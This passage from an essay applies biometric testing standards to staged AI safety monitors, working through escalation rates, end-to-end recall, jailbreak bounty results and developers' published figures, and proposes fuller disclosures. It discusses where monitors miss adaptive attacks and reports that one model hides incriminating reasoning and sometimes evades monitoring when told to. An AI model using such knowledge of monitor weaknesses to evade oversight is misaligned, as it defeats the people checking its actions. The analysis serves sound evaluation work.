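Lowering the penetration rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts it by 90% but saves only 45% of the work, because the quick comparison still runs on every record. The stricter pre-selection will usually also miss more of the correct records. Annex D adds that for some databases and hardware, searching without pre-selection is more efficient. Similarly, a monitor whose first stage processes all traffic does a fixed amount of work that its escalation rate does not include.

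The annex is informative, so a tester can conform to the standard without publishing the curve of pre-selection error against penetration. The main text uses "shall" for workload and for the false-positive and false-negative rates, but only "should" for pre-selection error and penetration. This order of priority makes some sense, because the false-negative rate of the whole search already includes the records lost in pre-selection. From the required figures, a buyer can see how often the system fails and how much computing it needs, but can't tell which stage lost a record or predict the effect of changing the first stage's setting.

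### A ranked list or a strict threshold

NIST runs public tests of face recognition that use both kinds of success criterion. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests, explains both in a June 2026 talk. In "investigation", the threshold is zero and a person reviews a ranked list. In "lights out" identification, the system returns only candidates above a threshold and treats the result as correct. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example in which the top two candidates score 3.142 and 2.998 and the threshold is 3.0. If the second candidate were the right person, an investigator could still find them, but the automatic system would not return them.

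Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later photographs, using ten algorithms. Searches with many hard pictures, including a full profile, returned the portrait first with a high score. Among the failures, no algorithm returned the portrait in the top 50 candidates for one photograph. For another, only one algorithm returned it, at rank 15, and for a third it came first but with a weak score. A reviewer who reads all 50 names could find the portrait in the last two cases, but a system with a strict score threshold would probably miss it in both. The demonstration used only one man's face, so it gives no error rate.

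NIST's fingerprint test gives both rates for one algorithm. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to n fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports results for the company Tech5 on a database of 1.6 million index-finger records. The algorithm missed 0.04% of the correct records when they only had to rank first. When the false-positive rate had to be 0.1% or less, it missed 0.1%, two and a half times as many.

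The threshold doesn't always matter much. Neurotechnology reports that, on the same class of fingerprints, its algorithm missed the enrolled person in 0.02% of searches whether the false-positive limit was 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. With around 10,000 searches for enrolled people, that is about two misses at each limit.

Older face recognition results show how much the threshold can matter when the images are poor. In NIST's March 2020 test, Paravision's algorithm was the best at matching profile views. According to Paravision's *Performance Assessment* (2020), it missed 11% of people at a false-positive rate of 10%, 18% at a rate of 1%, and 39% at a rate of 0.1%. The cause, according to NIST (2019), was that for at least 5% of images, algorithms often ranked the right person first but with a score too low for a threshold to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

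Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the 39% does not describe current systems. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an NEC algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### From the test report to the press release

The same article also states that NEC's systems identified people correctly "99.85 percent of the time". That figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, at one threshold. The false-positive rate matters more for an operator who searches mostly for people who are not in it. NEC is more careful on its website, where *NIST Validation* gives its 2022 miss rate of 0.17% together with the false-positive rate of 0.1%.

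The standard applies to the tester's report and does not oblige a vendor to quote the whole table. In August 2026 the company Idemia announced that it had come first in NIST's tests on police photographs. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists this among the key facts, along with a cut of more than 40% in visa identification errors since the company's 2025 entry. A buyer cannot learn from either fact how many people the system would miss, or at what threshold.

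Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* says that vendors increasingly use NIST results to persuade government agencies and companies. One result it reports for the vendor ROC is a miss rate at rank 12, which counts a miss only when the right record is not among the first twelve candidates. This suits an examiner who reads all twelve, but it is too lenient for a system that acts on the first.

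In his slides, Grother describes the benchmarks as neither certification nor a procurement decision. Years earlier, he had told a magazine that the accuracy of face recognition cannot be stated as a single percentage (Leonard, 2018, *Facial recognition*).

### From the laboratory to the field

A complete table of test results can still be a poor predictor of how a system will perform in use. In *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield describe a disconnect between test results and system operators' own judgments of performance. They argue that testers can usually measure only a proxy for what they want to know. A test result reflects everything about the test, including the equipment, the room and the attitudes of the volunteers, and testers can't list all of these influences, let alone control them.

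The 2002 guide separates tests of algorithms on stored samples, tests of complete systems in a simulated setting, and tests in actual use. For the first kind, it suggests a database that is neither too hard nor too easy, so that differences between algorithms are visible. The resulting error rates are useful for ranking algorithms, but their absolute size depends partly on how difficult the testers made the database. Tests in actual use don't have this problem, but their error rates are hard to measure because nobody may know for certain who was at the scanner. An operator who wants to measure a monitor's recall on live traffic has the same difficulty, because the true labels may be unknown.

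Grother writes that face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then he lists caveats, such as twins and covered faces. These conditions amount to a success criterion. Each one removes hard cases from the denominator, so an operator needs to know how many real searches meet them all.

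An average can also hide large differences between groups. Grother reports one algorithm's false match rates at a threshold where the nominal rate was 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. An operator whose users differ from the test population could therefore have a false match rate many times higher than the published one.

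### Impostors who make no effort

The false match and false accept rates above mostly come from "zero-effort" attempts, as Mansfield and Wayman call them, in which the impostor presents their own finger or face as if trying to match their own record. In a test of signature recognition, the impostor signs their own name, whereas a forger would usually imitate someone else's signature. Mansfield and Wayman suggest a second measure with active imitation for such systems, but their guide does not cover the method or the skill required. The scope of the ISO/IEC standard also excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system.

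A false match rate of one in a million is the chance that a random stranger matches. It does not measure how the system responds when someone holds a photograph of the person they are impersonating up to the camera. Grother distinguishes this kind of spoofing, which raises false matches, from evasion, which raises misses. In evasion, someone already in the database changes their appearance so that a search will not find them.

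Evasion is the closer parallel for safety classifiers, since someone who writes a harmful prompt usually wants the classifier to miss it. Recall measured on undisguised prompts is a zero-effort figure. Adding attacks to the test helps only with attacks of the same type. Grother reports this for morphs, which blend two people's faces into one passport photo that both can use. Software that examines a single image can detect morphs well if it was trained on morphs from the same program, but it does not generalize to programs it has not seen. Comparing the suspect photo with a live picture of the traveler generalizes better, because the software can check identity instead of looking for traces of a particular program.

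## What do developers disclose about monitors that work in stages?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all built monitors that work in two stages, because running a strong classifier on every exchange costs too much. A cheap check examines all the traffic and passes a small part of it to a more expensive classifier, which may block the exchange or send it to a person.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card describes a monitor whose first stage is a fast classifier that only decides whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. Anthropic uses its activation probe as the first stage and a separate fine-tuned model as the second.

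The biometric terms carry over as follows.

| Fingerprint search | Staged monitor | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration rate | Escalation rate: share of all traffic passed to the next stage | s |
| Failure to acquire | Share of harmful cases that get no usable score and go through unchecked | u |
| Pre-selection error | Share of scored harmful cases that stage one does not pass on | e |
| False non-match rate | Share of harmful cases passed on that stage two clears | m |

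As in a database search, the escalation rate determines much of the cost. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, then

cost per exchange = c₁ + s × c₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives enough figures to check this. In Anthropic's first cascade, stage one used about a third as much compute as stage two and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run stage two on everything. Stage one accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Halving the escalation rate would have reduced the total by only about 12%. Anthropic instead replaced stage one with the probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalation fell to 5.5%. The total is then about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

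### From stage rates to end-to-end rates

With these symbols, the biometric formula for the false reject rate gives the share of harmful cases that a staged monitor misses:

end-to-end miss = u + (1 − u)e + (1 − u)(1 − e)m

Subtracting this from 1 gives a shorter form:

end-to-end recall = (1 − u)(1 − e)(1 − m)

The end-to-end false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that stage one passes to stage two, multiplied by the share of those that stage two flags.

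Suppose stage one scores every conversation in the invented example and escalates those in the high and middle bands. It escalates 1,075 of the 10,000 conversations, or 10.75%, and misses 15 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose stage two then catches 80% of the harmful conversations it receives and flags 10% of the benign ones.

| | Stage two's own report | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 68 / 85 = 80% | 68 / 100 = 68% |
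| False-alarm rate | 99 / 990 = 10% | 99 / 9,900 = 1.0% |

The first stage misses 15% of harmful conversations and the second misses 20% of the rest, so the whole system misses 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 32%. Quoting only the second stage's results would overstate the system's recall by 12 points and its false-alarm rate tenfold. The second stage is worth having because it raises recall to 68%, while flagging the high band without it catches only 60% of harmful conversations at the same 1.0% false-alarm rate.

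If stage one fails to score 2% of conversations, harmful and benign alike, and lets them through, the miss rate rises to 33.4%. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a screen for attacks and faults in water networks that avoids these extra misses. A fixed rule sends every failed first-stage call to the reviewer, a language model, instead of counting it as benign. In the invented example, the same rule would bring u back to zero and raise the escalation rate to 12.5%.

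The formula requires stage two's miss rate on the harmful cases that stage one sends to it. If a developer tests the two classifiers separately on the same 100 harmful cases and they catch 85 and 80, the cascade could catch from 65 to 80, depending on how much their misses overlap. Multiplying the two catch rates gives 68, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

A monitor's overall error rates also depend on the rule for combining its stages. In the cascade above, both stages must flag a conversation. In Google DeepMind's cascade, the first stage decides the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the answer, so they were not a cascade. The table applies all three rules to classifiers with the invented error rates,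 assuming that these rates hold on whatever traffic each classifier sees and that the classifiers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Traffic sent to stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 68% | 1.0% | 10.75% |
| Stage one flags the high band, stage two decides the middle band | 80% | 1.9% | 9.16% |
| Either may flag | 97% | 19% | 100% |

Adding stages under the first rule quickly lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the example of ten stages, each with 95% recall and a 52% false-alarm rate. The whole cascade has a false-alarm rate of only 0.14%, but its recall is about 60%, even though a developer could truthfully report 95% recall for every stage.

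### The published figures

The table compares four staged monitors. "Not given" means that the developer's account of the monitor and its tests has no such figure.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Google DeepMind, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-one recall | Not given at the deployed threshold | 96.0%, for biology-related content | Not given | 57.5% to 97.6% on five sets of attacks |
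| Stage-two recall | Not given | 83.8%, on hard cases | Not given | 79.4% to 93.9% on the same sets |
| Escalation rate | 5.5% of live traffic | Not given | Not given | About 8% of cases in offline tests |
| False alarms | 0.05% of live traffic refused | Precision only | Not given | 0.7% and 1.2% of ordinary prompts, probe alone |
| End-to-end result | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attack attempts | Not given | 94.8% recall for biology, 80.6% for cybersecurity | Combined weighted error |
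| Human review | Not part of the cascade | Experts review accounts, error rates not given | Staff review some accounts, error rates not given | Not part of the cascade |

No column has everything the end-to-end formula needs. Anthropic published an escalation rate without end-to-end recall, and OpenAI did the reverse for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI describes its public account as a summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers, so it may have measured some of the missing figures and kept them private. Miss rates for particular kinds of attack could plausibly help an attacker, which would be a reason to withhold them. An overall escalation or false-alarm rate seems less likely to help, and Anthropic has published its escalation rate.

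### Recall of one stage and of the whole system

OpenAI's 2025 figures for the two stages of its biology monitor come from different kinds of data. The first stage, a classifier, had 96.0% recall for anything related to biology, harmful or not, on data resembling production traffic, and OpenAI chose its threshold to reach at least 95%. The second stage, a reasoning monitor, scored 83.8% on a deliberately hard set that biology experts labelled, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The product of the two figures, 80.4%, isn't the system's recall, because dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognize as biology than ordinary ones, and most harmful requests are probably easier for the second stage than that test set.

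The model's own refusals are another layer, with the same problem. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical post, points out that OpenAI reported scores of 88% and 97% for the model's training on two test sets and 84% for the monitor on a different one. If the model fails on 12% of prompts and the monitor misses 16% of those failures, about 2% of prompts get past both. But prompts that get past the model may also be unusually hard for the monitor, so the true share could be higher.

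OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that outside testers submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the model, of which OpenAI checked 60, ten for each of six techniques. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI judged the other two to be grading errors. Even if all 58 prompts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 5%, and they covered only six techniques, which is a much smaller sample. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was patching at the time.

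OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) improves on this by reporting recall for the whole tiered system.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are presumably higher because a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a detection. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, the system would miss 1.3% of biology cases and 5.1% of cybersecurity cases. It missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many. Checking the answer as well as the prompt therefore adds much less protection than multiplying the miss rates suggests, especially for cybersecurity.

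These cases were again chosen to be challenging, and OpenAI's staff and outside experts validated them. The 94.8% probably understates how well the monitor handles ordinary harmful requests and overstates how well it handles attackers who adapt to it.

Anthropic measured robustness by how often paid attackers succeeded. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is a looser requirement than the one for a universal jailbreak.

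| Anthropic system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| First two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

This rate measures the whole system against attackers who adapt, so it is more informative than recall on stored prompts. But it is not a miss rate, because most attempts are steps towards an attack and one success may follow thousands of failures. The rate in the last row is also based on a single event. If attempts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the last-generation system's rate, so the ranking in the table is plausible but not firmly established.

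Anthropic reports that no participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade. It adds in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the main result would have too favorable a view of that system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports one result for the probe alone. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe's threshold allowed refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The deployed probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so it probably has a lower threshold for flagging and should miss fewer of those attacks. Anthropic could get a usable value of e by repeating the test at the deployed threshold, though that value would apply only to stored attacks.

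### Escalation and false alarms on real traffic

An escalation rate provides almost no information about recall. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, catching every harmful exchange instead of none would raise the first stage's escalation rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic's 5.5% escalation rate therefore mostly measures how many benign exchanges the second stage has to check.

Together, the escalation rate and the refusal rate show what the second stage achieves for users. Over a month in which Anthropic ran the complete system on live exchanges, it would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. Because almost all traffic is benign, the complete system's false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

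The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In the text, Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, a fall of 87%. Its comparison table lists 0.073% for its own implementation of the last-generation system, a fall of about 32%. The table also shows that the first cascade refused less, at 0.036%. The two baselines probably differ in their thresholds and versions. They may also measure different things, since *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes the 0.38% as an absolute rise in refusals, not a total.

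*Exstill* also reports that the original system's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (calculated here). This is close to an end-to-end recall, though only for synthetic attacks.

The benign examples affect detection as well as false alarms. In an experiment for the original system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that training on synthetic examples of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers think the examples helped the classifiers separate out the harmless queries used to set the thresholds.

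OpenAI reports that its 2025 monitor has a precision of 73.7% in the first stage and 64.7% in the second. The first stage escalates about 1.3 cases for every biology-related case, which is its recall divided by its precision. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, the first stage would escalate 2.6% of all traffic, but OpenAI doesn't disclose biology's actual share. The second stage's precision is even less informative about live traffic because it depends on how many harmful cases OpenAI put in the test set.

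For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. Much of the increase probably comes from a stricter policy on borderline requests. If instead the activity and the definition of harm had stayed the same, and every extra block were correct, the earlier safeguards could have caught at most about 10% of the harmful activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can inconvenience benign users and lets them retry on a less capable model. A false-alarm rate would show how often the safeguards block benign requests.

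Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It reports errors separately for each kind of data, which shows large differences that an average would hide.

| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
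| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, benign security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When the probe defers about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together have a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. The 8% comes from a test mix with many attacks and difficult benign questions. Live traffic contains fewer of both, so the probe would probably defer a smaller share of cases.

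The combined error is a weighted average in which Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. Explaining the weights is good practice, and close to what the biometric standard calls for when reporting a single number. But the printed averages match a weight of 2 for misses. With the stated weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.1% instead of 2.0%, and the selected probe's would be 4.2% instead of 2.6% (calculated here). Readers can use the separate error rates to apply other weights, which they couldn't do with the average alone.

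### Unscored cases and human reviewers

OpenAI's 2025 results include a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each stage. If this is the share of cases for which a stage returned a result, u is below 0.1% at each stage. Few other safety evaluations report anything similar. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that infrastructure bugs can have the same effect as a jailbreak, but gives no failure rate.

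The effect of a reviewer's mistakes depends on when the reviewer acts. If a person must confirm every flag before the system blocks anything, the reviewer is a third stage. In the invented example, a reviewer who confirms 90% of the harmful flags and rejects 80% of the benign ones would lower end-to-end recall from 68% to 61% and the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 0.2%. If the system blocks first and a person later decides whether to ban the account, the reviewer's mistakes affect who is banned but not which answers get through.

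OpenAI mostly describes the second arrangement. Its monitors block answers automatically, while biology experts help decide which accounts to ban. None of the three cards discussed so far gives a reviewer's miss rate or false-alarm rate in its account of the safeguards. An earlier OpenAI monitor relied on people more directly. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. This is a first-attempt rate for the automatic part of the system, because it did not cover users who reworded a blocked prompt and tried again. OpenAI was counting on human oversight for those users.

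With newer systems, people also respond to the AI's own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for the company's internal use of the model. The monitor looks for signs of misalignment, meaning harmful or unauthorized actions that the model takes on its own, and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI runs a similar monitor whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the computing power this requires as significant.

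OpenAI also uses flags to compare models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of correct flags is the number of bad actions multiplied by the monitor's recall. If recall were 80% for Sol and 60% for Astra, half as many flags would mean only a third fewer bad actions. Recall could plausibly be lower for Astra because OpenAI also found that it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and sometimes succeeds in evading monitoring when told to. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favor Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but the flag count doesn't establish its size.

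### Where the comparison with a database search fails

Someone testing a fingerprint system knows which stored record is the right one and can check whether the first step kept it, but nobody knows where all the harmful exchanges in live traffic are. To measure e directly, an operator would have to label a random sample of the conversations stage one cleared. In the invented example, stage one cleared 8,925 conversations, 15 of them harmful, so the operator would label about 600 to find one miss. If harm were a hundred times rarer, the operator would label about 60,000. Developers therefore use test sets to estimate first-stage misses, and the estimate is only as good as the match between those sets and real harmful traffic.

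People can also disagree about whether an exchange is harmful, whereas a fingerprint comes from one finger regardless of what examiners think. OpenAI lists "policy gray areas" among the remaining risks of GPT-5, because experts do not fully agree on which research with both beneficial and harmful uses to restrict. The same cascade could therefore have different values of e and m depending on who labelled the exchanges. An operator could reduce this problem by reporting separate results for cases on which the experts agreed.

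The rarity of harmful conversations also affects reviewers. Suppose the invented cascade keeps its error rates but only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 68 harmful ones and about 10,000 benign ones, so only about one in 148 flagged conversations would be harmful. Reviewers who correctly dismiss many cases in a row may get tired or start to expect that the next one is harmless. An error rate from a short test with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases would probably underestimate how often they make mistakes in this work.

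The largest difference from fingerprint searches is that attackers adapt to the monitor. A fingerprint record doesn't change to avoid a search, so the pre-selection error measured last month is still a reasonable estimate today. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards against the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. An attacker using it completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking turned off and 10.0% with it on. This fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack, so the 0% doesn't measure how well they stop new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours.

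OpenAI argues that a single missed answer matters less than these results might suggest, because causing severe harm would take many successful requests, and users who keep making them risk a ban. In one test of GPT-5, the system blocked people trying to jailbreak it about once every four messages. A monitor that catches 68% of harmful messages would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of three if its misses were independent. But misses are not independent once a user has found a method that works repeatedly. To support the argument, a developer would have to measure how many harmful answers such users receive before being banned.

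## Which curves should a safety evaluation disclose?

No developer of a staged monitor has published enough for an outsider to work out how much harm each stage lets through. The six disclosures proposed below are meant to fill that gap. Each reveals a particular kind of inflation, and several adapt plots that biometric testers already use.

| Disclosure | Inflation it exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Miss rate against false-alarm rate on logarithmic axes, with the deployed threshold marked and its source stated | A high AUROC or F1 with poor recall at a usable false-alarm rate; a threshold fitted to the test data |
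| 2. For each early stage, harmful cases missed against escalation rate, beside a random baseline | A later stage's results quoted for the whole system |
| 3. Generalised risk against coverage, with separate deferral rates for harmful and benign cases | An error rate lowered by deferring hard cases |
| 4. End-to-end rates with deferred cases counted as all missed, all caught, and as reviewers resolved them | The assumption of a perfect reviewer |
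| 5. For set-valued outputs, set coverage of each class against the share of undecided sets | Credit for naming both labels |
| 6. Attack success against number of attempts | A first-attempt rate quoted as protection against persistent attackers |

An evaluation of a single-stage classifier that always answers "harmful" or "benign" needs to disclose only the first and sixth curves and state how the evaluator counted unusable verdicts. It can also omit the sixth curve if nobody has a reason to disguise the material the classifier screens.

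### The threshold in use

False-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1% are less than a millimetre apart on a ten-centimetre linear axis running from 0% to 100%, although the second rate means ten times as many false alarms. On a logarithmic axis, they are as far apart as 1% and 10%. ISO/IEC advises against linear axes when error rates span several orders of magnitude. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so an evaluator who found no errors has to plot an upper limit on the error rate instead.

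Evaluators should note beside the deployed threshold whether they chose it using earlier traffic, a validation set or the test set itself. This can be hard to establish afterwards, even for the people who built the system. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited each decision made by their own defence, CASCADE, which allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. The released code contained four candidate values for the referral threshold, and the deployment files set one that is inconsistent with the recorded scores. In the version without a language model, the rule for blocking high-scoring requests blocked 24 of the first 48 requests and none of the remaining 4,952, because the software used different thresholds while it was warming up.

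The plotted rates should also come from counting decisions at the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts by similarity, found that a public implementation had instead interpolated between points on the ROC curve. It reported a false-alarm rate of 50.0% for one classifier at a threshold of 0.5, although the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of 21 configurations but did not affect AUROC.

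### A random baseline for early stages

A first stage that escalates a random share p of all traffic will, on average, miss a share 1 − p of the harmful cases. On a plot of misses against escalation rate, random selection is therefore a straight line from 100% missed at zero escalation to 0% missed at full escalation. This line is a useful baseline because a stage can reach high recall just by escalating a lot of traffic. Escalating 90% of conversations at random catches, on average, 90% of the harmful ones.

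In the invented example, stage one escalates 10.75% of conversations and misses 15% of the harmful ones. Random escalation at the same rate would miss 89.25% of them. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and random escalation at that rate would miss 94.5% of the harmful traffic.

The escalation rate has to reflect real traffic. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, e the share of harmful cases that stage one misses and f the share of benign cases it passes on, then

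escalation rate = π(1 − e) + (1 − π)f

With π = 1%, e = 15% and f = 10%, this gives the 10.75% above. On a test set that is half harmful, the same stage would escalate 47.5% of cases and the random baseline would fall to 52.5%, so the stage would look much less selective even though its error rates had not changed. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring e on labelled harmful cases and f on ordinary benign traffic, then combining them with an estimate of π.

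Trivial baselines can reveal faults in the test as well. About two thirds of the records in CASCADE's test set were texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper appeared with only one label. A rule based on only the wrapper caught 72.8% of attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's standalone 93-pattern rule engine caught 61.1% with a 6.0% false-alarm rate. Jiang found a similar fault in the robot benchmark's older scoring code by testing a robot that never moved. The code recorded 86.7% of the teapots in those trials as fallen.

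### Deferred and undecided cases

Generalised risk divides the classifier's errors on decided cases by the total number of cases, so a developer can't shrink the denominator by deferring. It still combines harmful and benign cases, so the plot also needs to show the deferral rate for each class. In the earlier example, when the invented classifier also deferred the low band's 15 harmful conversations, coverage hardly changed, but the deferral rate for harmful conversations rose from 25% to 40%.

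The CASCADE audit shows how much can depend on what happens to those deferred conversations. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş scored two versions of the system, one of which used a small language model to review some of the uncertain requests.

| CASCADE | Recall and false-alarm rate if referrals count as flags | Recall and false-alarm rate if only blocks count | Traffic referred to people |
|---|---|---|---|
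| Without the language model | 94.8%, 11.7% | 0.8%, 1.5% | 68.5% |
| With the language model | 94.8%, 11.7% | 42.3%, 4.7% | 38.6% |

If referrals count as flags, the two versions have identical error rates, but one sends 1,492 more of the 5,000 requests to people. Neither way of counting gives the recall of CASCADE together with its reviewers, because the test had no reviewers. The fourth disclosure therefore includes a third set of rates, measured on the reviewers' real decisions.

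Missing verdicts need the same treatment. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests language models as biosecurity screens, leaves out every case where a model declined to engage or returned an error. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 11 of the 29 toxin stand-ins on which it gave a verdict, a rate of 37.9%. The results for other models suggest that each one received 100 toxin stand-ins and 100 benign items. If so, counting missing verdicts as passes gives Opus a recall of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, which would be the right figures for a product in which work goes ahead without a verdict. Counting them as flags gives 82% and 18%, which would be right for a product in which a refusal stops the work.

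Set-valued outputs have a random baseline too. If a classifier catches a share r of harmful cases with single labels, then answering with both labels on a random share q of all cases raises its set coverage of harmful cases to

r + q(1 − r)

The invented classifier flags 60% of harmful conversations outright. Giving both labels to a random 9.16% of conversations would raise the share counted as caught to 63.7%, while giving them to the middle band raises it to 85%, so the classifier's hedging is well targeted. The plot should still show that a quarter of the harmful conversations remain undecided.

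### Success over repeated attacks

The attack curve shows the share of targets, such as individual forbidden questions, that attackers have broken after k attempts. The evaluator can plot it alongside the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the share expected if attempts were independent and each succeeded at the measured first-attempt rate p. An attack curve below the expected one suggests that some targets are harder than others, and an attack curve above it suggests that attackers are learning.

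Attackers often give up before they succeed, and when one stops after 20 attempts, we don't know whether the 21st would have worked. An evaluator can estimate the success rate at each attempt from the targets still under attack, then combine these rates using the formula for dependent attempts given earlier. The estimate will be too high if attackers tend to abandon the hardest targets, so the plot should also show how many targets remain at each attempt. It should state what the attackers knew about the monitor and whether they used automated tools, since either can change the curve more than a few extra attempts would.

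### A completed disclosure

For the worked example, suppose the first stage clears the low band and passes the other 1,075 conversations to a second stage, which blocks the high band and sends the middle band to the fallible reviewer from the earlier example. The developer set both thresholds on an earlier month's traffic. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful; each conversation counts once; no exclusions or unusable verdicts |
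| 1. Threshold | Blocking the high band, as deployed: misses 40% (30–50%), false alarms 1.0% (0.8–1.2%). Blocking the middle band too: misses 15% (9–24%), false alarms 10.0% (9.4–10.6%) |
| 2. Stage one | Escalates 10.75% of conversations and misses 15% (9–24%) of harmful ones; random escalation would miss 89.25% |
| 3. Deferral | Coverage 90.8%, generalised risk 1.14%; defers 25% of harmful and 9.0% of benign conversations |
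| 4. End to end, deferred cases all wrong | Misses 40%, false alarms 10.0% |
| 4. End to end, deferred cases all right | Misses 15%, false alarms 1.0% |
| 4. End to end, as the reviewer decided | Misses 25% (17–35%), false alarms 1.45% (1.2–1.7%) |
| 5. Set-valued outputs | None |
| 6. Repeated attacks | Not tested |

Without the end-to-end rows, a developer could quote the 80% recall on decided cases instead of the system's 75%. A reader might also assume, without the last row, that recall stays at 75% when people reword a blocked request.

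The example has only three bands, so its curves have only a few points. The curves for a classifier with finer scores would have a point for every threshold, and the developer could publish them as a small file of numbers.

### How much uncertainty to print

A safety evaluation should report each rate with a confidence interval and the number of cases used to calculate it. Mansfield and Wayman give two rules of thumb for planning a test, and readers can also use them to judge a finished one.

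The rule of 3 covers tests with no errors. It follows the same reasoning as the earlier formula for setting a threshold. The highest error rate p that is still plausible is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

No errors in 300 independent trials therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 1%.

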